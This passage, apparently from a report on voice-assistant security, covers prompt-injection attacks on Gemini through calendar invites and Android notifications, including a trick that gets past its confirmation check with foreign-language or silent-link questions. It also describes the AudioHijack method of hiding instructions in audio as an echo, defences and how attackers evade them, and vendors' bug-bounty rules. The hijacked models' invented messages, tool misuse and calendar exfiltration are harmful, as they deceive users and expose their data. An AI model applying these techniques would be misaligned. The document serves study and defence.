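Anything of 2.4 or above counts as "very likely". Combined with the impact, this made four scenarios critical: video streaming, opening the windows, stealing emails and the worm. The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, but its list gives 10 out of 14, which is 71%. The 73% figure would fit 11 out of 15, and Witts reports that the team presented 15 exploits at Black Hat.

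The scale is rather severe, since switching on somebody's lights counts as a high risk, the same as finding out where they are. "Likely" describes how easily an attacker could carry out the attack, not how many people will try.

The researchers then estimated how far five defences would reduce the danger. One of these, for example, would work out Gemini's answer twice, with and without the outside text, and ask the user for confirmation if the resulting actions differed. To get past all five, they reasoned, an attacker would need a cluster of powerful processors, expert knowledge of AI, details of Google's defences and several months. The new likelihood was

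(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 1.17

which counts as "unlikely" because it is just below 1.2. One more point on any of the six questions would have raised the average to 1.33, and the most harmful attacks would have gone back from medium to high risk. The researchers did not test the defences, so the reassuring result depends on their guesses about what an attacker would need.

### Google's first set of defences

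The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop mitigations, met them online on 6 March, and paid a reward, though Witts does not give the amount. In its statement for the paper, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them. It also said that it had sped up work on its defences and tested them with the original prompts and many variations.

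Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, thanks the three researchers by name and describes five layers:

- Classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise malicious instructions, filter emails, files and other material before Gemini uses it.
- Extra instructions placed around this material remind Gemini to stick to the user's task.
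- Gemini removes suspicious links and does not load images from outside addresses.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting an event.
- A notice tells the user when Google has blocked an attack.

Nassi and colleagues write that these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place during their tests. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that the problem would "be with us for a while", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*.

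### From the calendar to the notification bar

Yair reported his next attack on 17 August 2025, less than two weeks after the Black Hat talk. On Android, Gemini has a Utilities agent that can read the phone's notifications aloud. Yair found that text in a notification could carry instructions to Gemini, much as a calendar title could. WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and SMS all create notifications, so anyone who can send the victim a message can try the attack. The Hacker News reports that the feature does not exist on iPhones or the web, which limits the attack to Android.

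The simplest use of the hidden instructions was to change what Gemini said. Yair had it announce a fake message from the victim's manager, asking for documents to be uploaded to a shared folder. He didn't need to know anyone's name, because Gemini had already loaded the real notifications by the time it followed his instructions. He could tell it to attribute the fake message to the first genuine sender it found. An attacker could therefore send the same text to thousands of strangers, and each would hear the fake message attributed to someone they knew.

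Google's confirmation step offers no protection here, because Gemini performs no risky action. The victim does what the false message asks.

Opening a window was harder. When Yair used the old delay, telling Gemini to act once the user said "yes" or "thanks", Gemini refused every time. In later variations, Gemini opened the window if the user asked directly, or if the hidden text made Gemini ask whether to open it and the user answered "yes".

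Yair inferred from this that Google had added a check that compares the user's reply with the last thing Gemini said. "Yes" is a sensible answer to "Do you want to open the window?" but not to a summary of the day's messages. His explanation may be wrong in its details, because he was testing from outside and Google has not published how the check works, but he was able to use it to predict what would get past the check.

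### Two questions and one "yes"

If Yair was right, the attacker needs a conversation in which Gemini asks about the window and the user agrees, thinking they are agreeing to something else. Yair called this Fake Context Alignment and found two ways to do it.

In the first, Gemini asks about the window in a language the victim does not understand, then asks a harmless question in English, such as whether that was all they needed. The victim assumes the foreign sentence is a glitch and says "yes" to the English question. Because both questions are in the record, the check treats the answer as permission.

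The second way uses a difference between what Gemini writes and what it says aloud. Gemini's speech output skipped web addresses covered by clickable text, and Yair found that he could put the question about the window into such a link. The question appeared on the screen, but Gemini did not read it aloud. The victim heard an apology for an error and a question about whether they were still there.

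Yair then combined the two, so that Gemini wrote the question in Chinese and hid it in a silent link. Even a victim who glanced at the phone might not have understood what they were agreeing to.

The self-issued commands on the Echo also got past a request for confirmation, but the attacker's recording supplied the "yes". In the Gemini attack, the owner says it, so speaker recognition would not help.

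### Why speech helps the attacker

A user would be more likely to notice this attack in a text chat, where they could reread the odd question and think before replying. A spoken conversation moves on, and the user has only their memory of what Gemini said.

Gemini also opens the microphone automatically after it asks a question, which is convenient for the user but lets the attacker prompt a reply when they need one. The calendar attack depended on the user saying thanks, whereas in the newer attack Gemini asks a question that almost anybody would answer with "yes".

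People are also most likely to have their notifications read to them when they cannot look at the phone, since somebody holding it can swipe down and read them. A driver hears only the spoken part of the conversation, and the silent link exploits this. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* also singles out hands-free use as the most worrying case.

Yair did not test the attack on people who were unaware of it, so it is unclear how many would answer "yes" after an unexpected sentence in Chinese. Some would probably stop and check the phone. However, residents in the household trial of the Echo attack blamed a bug for wrong answers and long delays, which suggests that many would carry on.

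### What the attacks achieved

| Effect | Invitations and emails (2025) | Notifications (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or abuse in Gemini's replies | Shown | Shown |
| Opening windows, switching on a boiler or lights | Shown | Shown |
| Opening a web page that reveals the phone's rough location or starts a download | Shown | Shown |
| Joining a Zoom call with video | Shown | Shown |
| Deleting calendar events | Shown | Not reported |
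| Sending email subjects or meeting titles to an outsider | Shown | Not reported |
| Inventing a message from a real contact | Not reported | Shown |
| Storing a false fact in long-term memory | Tried without success | Shown |
| Setting up a task that repeats every day | Tried without success | Shown |

For the Zoom call, Yair had to get past another new defence. Gemini now checked web addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous sites, and refused to open any it did not classify as safe. But it followed redirects without asking for confirmation, so an address with a good reputation could send the phone on to Zoom. In the demonstration, Yair used SafeBreach's own address and set the test phone to connect to a local server instead of the real website. A criminal would need a website that had been harmless for a while, which would take time but little skill to set up.

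The attacks in the last two rows of the table are the most worrying. The owner would notice a window opening by itself and could close it. In the memory test, Gemini stored "Danny" as the victim's name, which is harmless, but a false fact about a bank or an employer could do harm. Gemini keeps such facts with the user's Google account, so an attack on a phone could affect answers on a laptop or smart speaker months later. The repeating task set Gemini to read the victim's recent messages every day at 8 pm, which could in principle expose the victim to new instructions each evening, although SafeBreach does not report testing that.

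Yair needed only trial and error on his own device, not a cluster of processors or inside knowledge of Google's defences. Google had not installed exactly the five defences that Nassi and colleagues had assessed, so this does not directly refute their estimate, but it suggests that they overestimated how much an attacker would need.

### Fixed in 89 days, published after 290

Google treated the report as a high priority. On 14 November 2025, 89 days after receiving it, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated both the injections through notifications and the delayed use of tools. SafeBreach waited until June 2026 to publish, more than six months after the fix. Both companies kept within the usual practice of coordinated disclosure.

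Google made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The Hacker News reports that SafeBreach lists no CVE identifier and that there is no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. However, victims might have mistaken such an attack for a malfunction and never reported it. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* is a public entry for the flaw in a database of AI incidents.

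SafeBreach's post doesn't mention a reward or a severity rating. Google's rules for AI flaws determine whether a report of this kind earns money, and they treat hijacked actions differently from false statements in a model's output.

Users who do not want to rely on the classifier can disconnect the Utilities app in Gemini's settings or withdraw the Google app's permission to read and answer notifications. Either change removes the feature, which drivers especially may miss.

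### Is a better classifier enough?

SafeBreach argues that the design itself is at fault, because a single model receives the vendor's instructions and outside text together, and an attacker only has to look legitimate enough. It says vendors should therefore rethink how their assistants handle trust instead of patching one attack route at a time.

SafeBreach sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe that vendors' own fixes will keep failing, and its post ends by inviting readers to talk to one of its experts. But Google and OpenAI, which have the opposite interest, say much the same. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said in December 2025 that such flaws were "unlikely to ever" be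 fully solved in browsers that act for the user.

One advantage of a classifier is that Google can update it for everyone at once. Another is that it works before the malicious text reaches Gemini, so it can stop false messages as well as unwanted actions. Gavish describes how Google collects new attacks, generates many variations of each, retrains its classifiers on them, and then simulates attacks with and without the improved defence to see how much it helps. He reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell what share of malicious messages still gets through.

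The difference matters because messages cost almost nothing to send. If a classifier catches 99% of malicious messages, an attacker who sends one to each of 10,000 phones would still get about 100 past it. The attack would fail on most of those 100 phones if few of their owners used Gemini to read their notifications.

SecurityWeek reports that in tests on Gemini 2.0, an older model, attackers who adapted to the defences did better in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) has since described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways to find weaknesses before others do. This should eliminate the easy attacks, but a classifier trained on known attacks and their variations may still miss a new kind of attack.

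In January 2026, two months after Google's confirmation, the security company Miggo described another attack through a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could often read. According to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026), Google had a separate model for detecting malicious prompts, but it missed the instructions because they looked harmless. Miggo may have found the flaw before the November update, so the attack doesn't prove that the update failed. Such instructions are difficult to detect because a user might also ask Gemini to create an event and put a summary in it.

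The alternative is to limit what the model can do after it has read outside text, whatever that text contains. Gavish calls such fixed rules deterministic defences and lists confirmations, link checks and limits on combining tools. Google can change them faster than it can retrain a classifier. But Yair's attack got past a confirmation, apparently because the check relied on a record of the conversation that the attacker could influence.

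A stricter confirmation would avoid this. The assistant could use ordinary program code, not the model, to ask "Open the living-room window?" aloud in the user's own language and accept only the next answer. Injected text could not change the wording, hide the question in a link or add a second one. SafeBreach makes a related recommendation, that vendors track everything the assistant communicates, including the parts a user does not notice. SafeBreach does not say in its post whether Google changed the check or the silent links. If Google changed only the classifier, an attacker who finds a new way past it may be able to reuse the rest of Yair's method.

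SafeBreach is therefore right that the classifier leaves the cause in place, but the classifier can still help, just as filters make email usable even though providers have never solved spam. A missed instruction can do more harm than a missed spam message, however, if it triggers an action that is hard to undo, such as unlocking a door. A fixed confirmation seems worth the extra seconds for such actions, while a classifier may be enough for a request to dim the lights. Neither would stop Gemini from reading out an invented message from the user's boss, which remains the hardest part of the problem.

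### Alexa+ and Siri

Most published attacks of this kind target Gemini, but that may be because researchers have paid more attention to it rather than because it is weaker. Alexa+ also reads text that strangers may have written, such as emailed documents. Amazon had its own testers attack Alexa+, according to The Register's *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas* (2025).

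All these attacks on Gemini require a request from the user, but similar attacks on Apple's products might not. Nassi and colleagues warned in 2025 that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, automatically summarises incoming notifications, so a malicious message would reach the model as soon as it arrived. They did not test this, and a model that only writes summaries can do far less damage than one that controls windows. The risk would grow if the same model could also use Siri's tools.

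## AudioHijack and instructions hidden in sound

AudioHijack is a method of altering a recording so that an AI model misbehaves when somebody asks about the recording. When a user asks for a summary of an altered podcast, for example, the model might download a file or email the user's calendar to a stranger. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the method on 13 openly available audio-language models, which take sound as direct input, and on three models that Microsoft and the French company Mistral run for customers. They presented the results in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

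On the three hosted models, 41% to 65% of attempts to misuse a tool such as web search or email succeeded. However, the researchers had already checked that the audio worked on a model they ran themselves. They sent it to the companies' servers as files and did not attack a phone or smart speaker.

### A recording the user asks about

In AudioHijack, the victim is the user of an audio-language model, whereas most earlier attacks on these models were jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the model to get answers it is supposed to refuse. The AudioHijack attacker can alter the recording but does not know what the user will ask about it and cannot see the conversation. This is indirect prompt injection, like the attacks on Gemini that used calendar invitations and phone notifications, but with sound instead of text.

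Chen and colleagues describe several ways for such a recording to reach a model. A user may upload a song or a video. In an online meeting with an AI note-taker, any participant can play the audio into their microphone. A self-hosted assistant such as OpenClaw, which people can use through WhatsApp and Slack, may fetch audio from a message or web page without anyone asking it to.

The idea dates from *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023). The four researchers altered pictures and sounds so that a model wrote the attacker's instruction into its answer, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. They called their examples "initial proofs of concept". The models were fairly simple, and the researchers did not limit the size of the alterations or try to hide them. One of the four, Ben Nassi, later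 worked on the calendar attack on Gemini.

They left two problems for others: making the alteration imperceptible, and finding one that works on any recording. AudioHijack is an attempt at the first. The second remains unsolved, so the attacker has to prepare each recording separately. Lead researcher Meng Chen told IEEE Spectrum that this takes about half an hour. AI Nexus Daily republished the article as *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026).

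### How the model comes to instruct itself

The simplest attack would be to mix a spoken command into the recording, but the user would hear it, and some models do not follow spoken instructions. An attacker could also try to alter the recording so that the model's internal representation of it matches that of a written command. Chen and colleagues rejected this method because models represent sound and text too differently for it to work reliably.

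AudioHijack alters a recording so that the model's answer is very likely to contain text the attacker has chosen, such as an announcement that the model will now search the web for something. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and bases each piece on everything that came before, including its own words, so it then tends to continue as if the user had asked for the search. In some attacks that make the model use a tool, the chosen text is the tool request itself, in the format the software requires.

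An AudioHijack recording does not need to contain hidden speech. An attacker who targets a transcription service wants it to produce a false transcript, and anyone who reads that transcript can see the command. With AudioHijack, the command may first appear in the model's answer.

The attacker looks for an altered recording x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

average of L(x′, q, r) over many requests q + α × E(x′) + β × A(x′)

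L measures how far the model is from giving the answer r when the user makes the request q. E measures how much the recording differs from one with a natural echo. A adds a penalty when the model's attention to the recording is too low. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

### Gradients through a step that rounds

To use gradient descent, the attacker has to calculate how a tiny change in the sound would affect the answer. This is fairly straightforward for nine of the 13 models, which pass the sound to the language model as continuous numbers. Three others convert the sound into tokens by replacing each short piece with the nearest entry from a fixed list, and one uses both methods. The conversion is much like rounding, so most tiny changes have no effect on what the language model receives.

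Suppose the list has only three entries, with the values 0, 1 and 2, and a piece of sound has the value 1.40. The nearest entry is 1. If the attacker raises the value to 1.45, the nearest entry is still 1, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped.

AudioHijack avoids this problem by giving every entry a weight based on how close it is to the sound. With a standard formula, the weights of the three entries are 17%, 46% and 37% when the value is 1.40, and 16%, 44% and 40% when it is 1.45. The last of the three, entry 2, gains weight before it becomes the nearest, so an attacker who wants the model to receive it can see that the change helped. The program still gives the model a single entry to calculate the answer. It uses the weights only to work out what to change next, and adds some randomness that this example leaves out.

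The usual shortcut of pretending the rounding did not happen fails here because the list of numbers that describes the sound differs in length from the list that describes a token to the language model.

Models with a shorter list of audio tokens seem much harder to hijack. SpeechGPT, the one model that mostly resisted, has only 1,000 audio tokens, and the attack succeeded on it in 15% to 42% of attempts, depending on the misbehaviour. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300 each and were much easier to hijack. Chen and colleagues think a short list gives the attacker fewer ways to steer the model. A vendor could in theory use a short list as a defence, though the model would probably lose detail it needs to understand tone of voice or music.

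### Working with any request

A recording tuned to one user request often fails when the user asks something else. On Mistral's open model Voxtral Mini, such recordings succeeded in 18% to 65% of attempts with other requests. The researchers therefore tuned each recording to 100 different requests at once, some typed and some spoken, which raised the success rate to more than 77% for every kind of misbehaviour.

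They also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier part of the conversation should influence the next word. In failed attacks, the user's request received most of the attention and the recording received little. AudioHijack therefore sets a minimum share of attention for the recording:

A(x′) = max(κ − W, 0)

W is the average share of attention that the recording receives while the model writes the chosen text, and κ is the minimum. If κ is 1.5% and the recording receives 1%, the penalty is 0.5 percentage points. At 1.5% or more, the penalty is zero and only the other terms affect the search. Adding this penalty raised the success rate by up to 14 percentage points for recordings tuned to many requests, and by 11 to 33 points for those tuned to only one.

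The attack still succeeded at least 64% of the time on Voxtral Mini when tuned on 20 requests instead of 100. The test requests were different from the tuning requests but came from the same two public collections, and real users may ask stranger questions than either collection contains.

### An echo instead of a hiss

Most adversarial audio adds a faint layer of noise, which people may hear as electronic hiss. Chen and colleagues instead disguise the alteration as the echo of a room, an idea from their earlier work. They divide the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and pass each through a filter that imitates an echo. The filters start as a measurement from a real room, and the search adjusts them until the attack works. The program blends the edges of the pieces and restores the original volume.

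The table compares this with two ways of adding noise, using the average signal-to-noise ratio on five models.

| Type of recording | Noise with a fixed limit on its height | Noise with a penalty for its power | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 9.9 dB | 22.2 dB | 29.3 dB |
| Everyday sounds | 12.8 dB | 25.3 dB | 28.6 dB |
| Music | 14.7 dB | 27.2 dB | 30.1 dB |

At 29.3 dB, the alteration has about one 850th of the recording's power. But the comparison favours the echo method, because the researchers measured the noise against the original recording and the echo against a version that already had a natural echo. The figures in the last column therefore mostly leave out the change a listener would notice first, that the recording now sounds as if it was made in a different room. The researchers considered this the fairer comparison, and their view has some merit, since an ordinary echo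 does not make anybody suspicious.

The researchers call the result imperceptible but rely on computer measures of audio quality and report no listening test. One measure estimates how people would rate a speech recording on a scale that ends at about 4.5. It gave the echo 3.16, clearly better than the 2.23 for the better kind of noise but short of a perfect score. A user who had never heard the original would probably suspect nothing, but the podcaster who recorded it might notice the echo.

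AudioHijack alters sound that people can hear, so a microphone that ignores ultrasound would offer no protection. Some news reports described the sounds as inaudible, which wrongly suggests that the attack uses ultrasound.

### Results on the 13 open models

Chen and colleagues tested whether they could make a hijacked model misbehave in six ways: claim that it could not hear the recording, refuse a harmless request, state something false, give the user a phishing link, take on a different personality or misuse a tool. For each of the first five, they prepared two attacks and tried both on every model with 100 unfamiliar requests, for 13,000 attempts in total. Three commercial language models judged whether each answer showed the intended misbehaviour. The average success rate was between 84% and 94%, depending on the misbehaviour.

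Only three of the 13 models could use tools: Ultravox, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini. The researchers gave them tools to search the web, download a file, list calendar events and send an email. The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the task and the format of the chosen text. The paper's abstract gives the same range for the attack as a whole, so its lowest and highest figures come from these three models rather than all 13.

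The most difficult task was to list the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. On Voxtral Mini, 63% of attempts got the model to use the tools, 97% of those requests had the correct format, and 96% of the correctly formatted ones ran with the right details:

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59

Most of the failed attacks on Voxtral Mini failed because the model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. The test had no built-in confirmation step, but the model's requests stopped more attacks than some of the defences the researchers tried later. Similarly, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes corrected false statements a sentence after making them.

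The attack also needs a long enough recording. The standard length was 15 seconds. On Voxtral Mini, 10-second recordings still gave a success rate of at least 75%, but at 7.5 seconds the rate fell to as low as 63%. Altering a fixed amount of audio works less well in a longer recording, because the model's attention is spread over more sound. Altering 15 seconds made Gemma 3n, Google's small open model, respond that it could not hear the audio in 97% of attempts when the recording lasted one minute, but in 58% when it lasted ten minutes. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. The researchers' hardware could not handle anything longer, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on an hour-long meeting.

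### The hosted models of Microsoft and Mistral

The researchers then tested three hosted models, which customers use over the internet. For each misbehaviour, they took 50 attempts that had succeeded on a local model and repeated them on the hosted one.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
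| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes its personality | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

With about 50 attempts per cell, the difference between 58% and 65% for tool misuse could easily be chance. The lower figures for Voxtral Small are more consistent, probably because the researchers reused the audio they had made for Voxtral Mini. They had made the audio for Voxtral Mini and Microsoft's hosted model on close counterparts that anyone can download. The two Mistral models have the same audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers, but Voxtral Small has a much larger language model. The audio could still push Voxtral Small towards a refusal, but seldom got it to write an exact web address.

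The percentages apply only to audio that had already worked once, so they overstate the chance that a new recording would succeed. This selection is fairer than it looks, because a real attacker would also test recordings beforehand and discard the failures. But the researchers apparently repeated whole attempts, including user requests that had already led to success, and a real attacker can choose only the recording, not the user's request.

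The term "voice agents" can also mislead here, because the tests included no finished product. The researchers reached the models through a developer interface and supplied the tools themselves, with the same definitions as in the local tests. They did not know exactly how the companies' software presents these tools to the model, so the attack worked despite at least one unfamiliar detail. But a finished product might restrict the tools, filter the audio or ask the user before sending an email.

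### Why published weights matter

AudioHijack is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs the parameters (weights) of the target model or a closely related one. Mistral publishes the weights of Voxtral Mini, and Microsoft publishes those of Phi-4-Multimodal, which lets companies run the models on their own computers and researchers study them. Attackers can also use the published weights to test a recording privately before sending anything to the vendor.

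A service built on an open model is therefore exposed if an attacker can guess which model it uses, even if the company never reveals it. The vendor also can't take back weights it has published. If Microsoft retrained its model and published the new version, attackers could prepare new recordings. If it kept the new version private, attackers would have to hope that recordings made with the old version also worked on the new one. The results for Voxtral Small suggest that this would make attacks less reliable without stopping them, although Voxtral Small differs from Voxtral Mini in more than a round of retraining.

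The evidence on closed models is much more limited. Chen told IEEE Spectrum that models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack because little is known about how they are built. He also said that closed models often contain open components, such as audio encoders, and that his team was looking into attacks on these. Voxtral Small is a partial example, since the audio transferred to a different language model with the same encoder. But both models come from the same company, and the paper reports that transfer between model families is still poor. It describes no successful attack on ChatGPT or Gemini.

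The preprint *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. Three of the four researchers worked at Google DeepMind. The team writes that its findings can help companies decide whether to publish such models at all. Withholding a model would protect a company's own service to some extent, but it would also shut out the independent researchers who find these flaws.

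### Across a room

In the Futurism article *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Christian imagines a video playing in the background that hijacks a smart speaker and gives criminals access to photos and bank accounts. Chen and colleagues did not test this. They fed audio files directly to the model and left phones and smart speakers for future work. Eugene Bagdasarian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the lead researcher of the 2023 study, told IEEE Spectrum that compression and other processing could weaken the attack in practice, though he considers the problem of attacks through sound and images essentially unsolved.

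Instructions disguised as an echo may be particularly fragile when played in a room, because the room adds its own echo. However, Chen said that in more recent, unpublished studies his team had injected audio into a live voice chat.

Sadasivan and colleagues designed their attack for playback through the air from the start. They made two- or four-second bursts of noise that caused Qwen2-Audio to write a wake phrase, a request to delete calendar events or a request to send money. When they supplied the noise as a file, each burst produced exactly the intended words in all ten runs, even when its amplitude was limited to 1% of the maximum. To prepare the noise for a real room, they shifted it in time, added other noise and blanked out parts of it at random during the search, much as in QFA2SR. They report that the attack also worked when a loudspeaker played the noise.

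This is the better evidence for attacks across a room, but it has limits. In the file tests, the model received only the noise, whereas a hijacked recording in Chen's tests had to compete with a user's request. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen2-Audio had no separate wake-word detector and no password for payments. The tests therefore show that it wrote the words of a command, not that any money would have moved.

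The researchers also tested noise that only disrupts a user's speech. At the lowest volume, it severely confused the model in 15.45% of 2,000 speech samples, compared with 5.65% for random noise of similar strength. Loud household noise, such as a vacuum cleaner, could probably disrupt the model as much.

With AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues showed that altered audio can override a user's request and misuse tools on commercial servers. Sadasivan and colleagues reported noise attacks that still work after the sound has travelled through the air. An attack that does both would endanger smart speakers, but the published studies do not show one against a commercial device. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a preprint, also examines hidden audio instructions for AI agents.

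### Warnings and self-checks

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues added an explanation of the attack to Voxtral Mini's instructions, with an example of a normal answer and a hijacked one. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points. Refusals and phishing links were exceptions, which the IEEE Spectrum article omits when it gives the reduction as 7%. The warning helps little because the model cannot detect that the words it is about to write came from the recording.

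They then had the model check its own answer against the user's request. This check detected 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. It worked better on obviously malicious answers but almost never caught a false refusal, since a model might reasonably say "I can't help with that".

Because attacks are rare, even a 4% false alarm rate would make most alarms false. Suppose a service processes 100,000 recordings and 100 of them are malicious. The check would catch 28 attacks and wrongly flag nearly 4,000 harmless recordings, so about one alarm in 140 would be real. The service could still ask for confirmation when a recording fails the check, but it could hardly block every such recording.

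### Looking for signs in the audio

Other defences test how the model reacts to changes in the recording. One hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's predictions change. At its best setting, it misclassified 21% of attacks and 21% of harmless recordings, which is too many errors for most products.

The researchers also adapted WaveGuard, but it did little better than guessing. The test was not quite fair, because the original WaveGuard compares transcripts, which an audio-language model does not necessarily produce. The researchers compared the model's word probabilities instead and suspect these are too unstable for the purpose. The poor result also fits the attack's design, since a mild distortion that removes a thin layer of noise may leave an echo largely intact.

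The only method that worked well examined the model's internals. AudioHijack has to shift the model's attention from the user's request to the recording, which leaves a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier trained on these patterns caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

An attacker who knows about the classifier can lower the minimum share of attention. When the researchers did this, the classifier caught only 69% of the attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attack's success rate also fell by up to 10 percentage points, but the attacker still gains overall. If the original attack succeeds 90% of the time and escapes detection 7% of the time, about 6% of attempts get through, compared with about 25% if the adapted attack succeeds 80% of the time and escapes detection 31% of the time. These rough estimates assume that detection does not depend on whether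 an attack succeeds. A vendor could retrain the classifier on the weaker attacks, but the researchers do not report trying this.

Only someone who runs the model can inspect its attention, and hosted services normally return just the answer. A developer who builds an app on Microsoft's or Mistral's servers therefore cannot use the best defence unless the company provides it.

Developers can still limit the damage. An app does not need permission to send emails while it summarises recordings. If it does need an email tool, the kind of fixed confirmation that would help Gemini could stop an attacker from stealing a calendar, but it would not keep a false statement or a phishing link out of a summary.

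### What Microsoft and Mistral said

Chen and colleagues reported the attack to Microsoft and Mistral and sent both companies working examples. They did so before publication, according to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. Their paper gives no dates and describes no reply from either company. The researchers have released their code and data, which helps others test defences but also saves attackers a good deal of work.

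In a statement to IEEE Spectrum, Microsoft thanked the researchers and pointed out that they had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that, in practice, developers build models into applications, and that Microsoft offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection. Microsoft did not dispute the results in the statement, but it also gave no severity rating and did not promise a fix.

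Christian thought the statement should make people hesitate before they connect anything important to Microsoft's voice models. That seems too harsh, because Microsoft is right that the tests do not show that anybody could steal a calendar through a finished Microsoft product. But the statement is less convincing as an answer to developers. They can restrict tools and add confirmations, as Microsoft suggests, but only Microsoft can retrain the hosted model or inspect its attention.

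Mistral did not answer IEEE Spectrum's request for comment before the article appeared. It may have replied to the researchers privately, so its silence towards the magazine is weak evidence of how it handled the report. It is unclear whether either company has since changed its models or the services around them. A developer could check by repeating the tests with the published code, but a failed attack would not show whether the company had fixed the flaw or merely updated the model.

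## What bug-bounty rules and laws require of voice-product vendors

Vendors decide for themselves which flaws their bug bounties pay for. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all accept some reports about AI models, but they base payments or severity ratings mostly on what the attack does to a victim. A researcher who makes an assistant mishear a song will usually earn little or nothing unless the mistake exposes someone's data or triggers an action.

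Laws in the EU, Britain and China regulate how vendors handle security reports about connected products. None mentions models that misrecognize speech, so whether the laws apply to such models is partly a matter of interpretation.

### Google's programmes

Google's device programme covers some of its smart speakers. In its March 2025 rules, Google listed the Nest Mini, the Nest Audio, two smart displays and the Nest x Yale door lock, but not the older Google Home Mini, the speaker Matt Kunze took over. Google offered up to $15,000 for a critical flaw and up to $1 million for a complete attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones. It has since raised the top reward to $1.5 million and cut payments for basic flaws, according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026).

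Google's device rules treat "proximal" attacks, in which the attacker has to be near the device, as remote. This helps researchers, because remote attacks generally earn more. An ultrasonic command seems to fit the definition, though Google's examples all involve radio, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Google also offers up to $100,000 for getting past a phone's lock screen, but nothing if the attacker uses "synthetic biometric data" such as a fake fingerprint. A cloned voice would probably count as synthetic.

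Google's general programme covers flaws in the servers behind a device, and until October 2025 its abuse programme covered attacks on Google's AI models. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, also from March 2025, had a category for "adversarial perturbation", meaning input that makes a model produce a highly unexpected output. A researcher could earn a reward for reliably causing a misclassification in a security control. Google excluded wrong outputs that offered no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm.

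An attack on voice matching fits the first description well because voice matching is a security control. A speech recogniser is not a security control, so a hidden command did not clearly fit either description, and the researcher had to convince Google that the attack was realistic.

The reward depended on the attack's impact and probability:

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
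|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Google's reward table may explain why it paid $5,000 for the EvilHarmony report. Google had called the impact high, and $5,000 was the most it normally paid for a high-impact attack of medium probability. The probability rating depended on what the attacker needs beforehand and whether the victim is likely to notice. Google's panel could depart from the table, but the amount suggests that it considered the attack harmful and only moderately likely.

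*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate Google programme for AI flaws. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini app, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise this to $30,000 (TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

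SecurityWeek says that Google's AI bounty program excludes prompt injection, while TechRadar lists it among the flaws covered. Both can be right if Google pays for the result of an injection rather than the injection itself. One of Google's examples of a qualifying bug is an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. If the prompt only makes Gemini produce an odd response, Google treats it as a content issue and asks people to report it through the product's feedback button.

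Under such a rule, SafeBreach's attack on an Android phone would probably qualify when it opened a window. The fake message from the victim's boss might not qualify, although a victim who obeyed it could lose much more.

### Microsoft's severity scale

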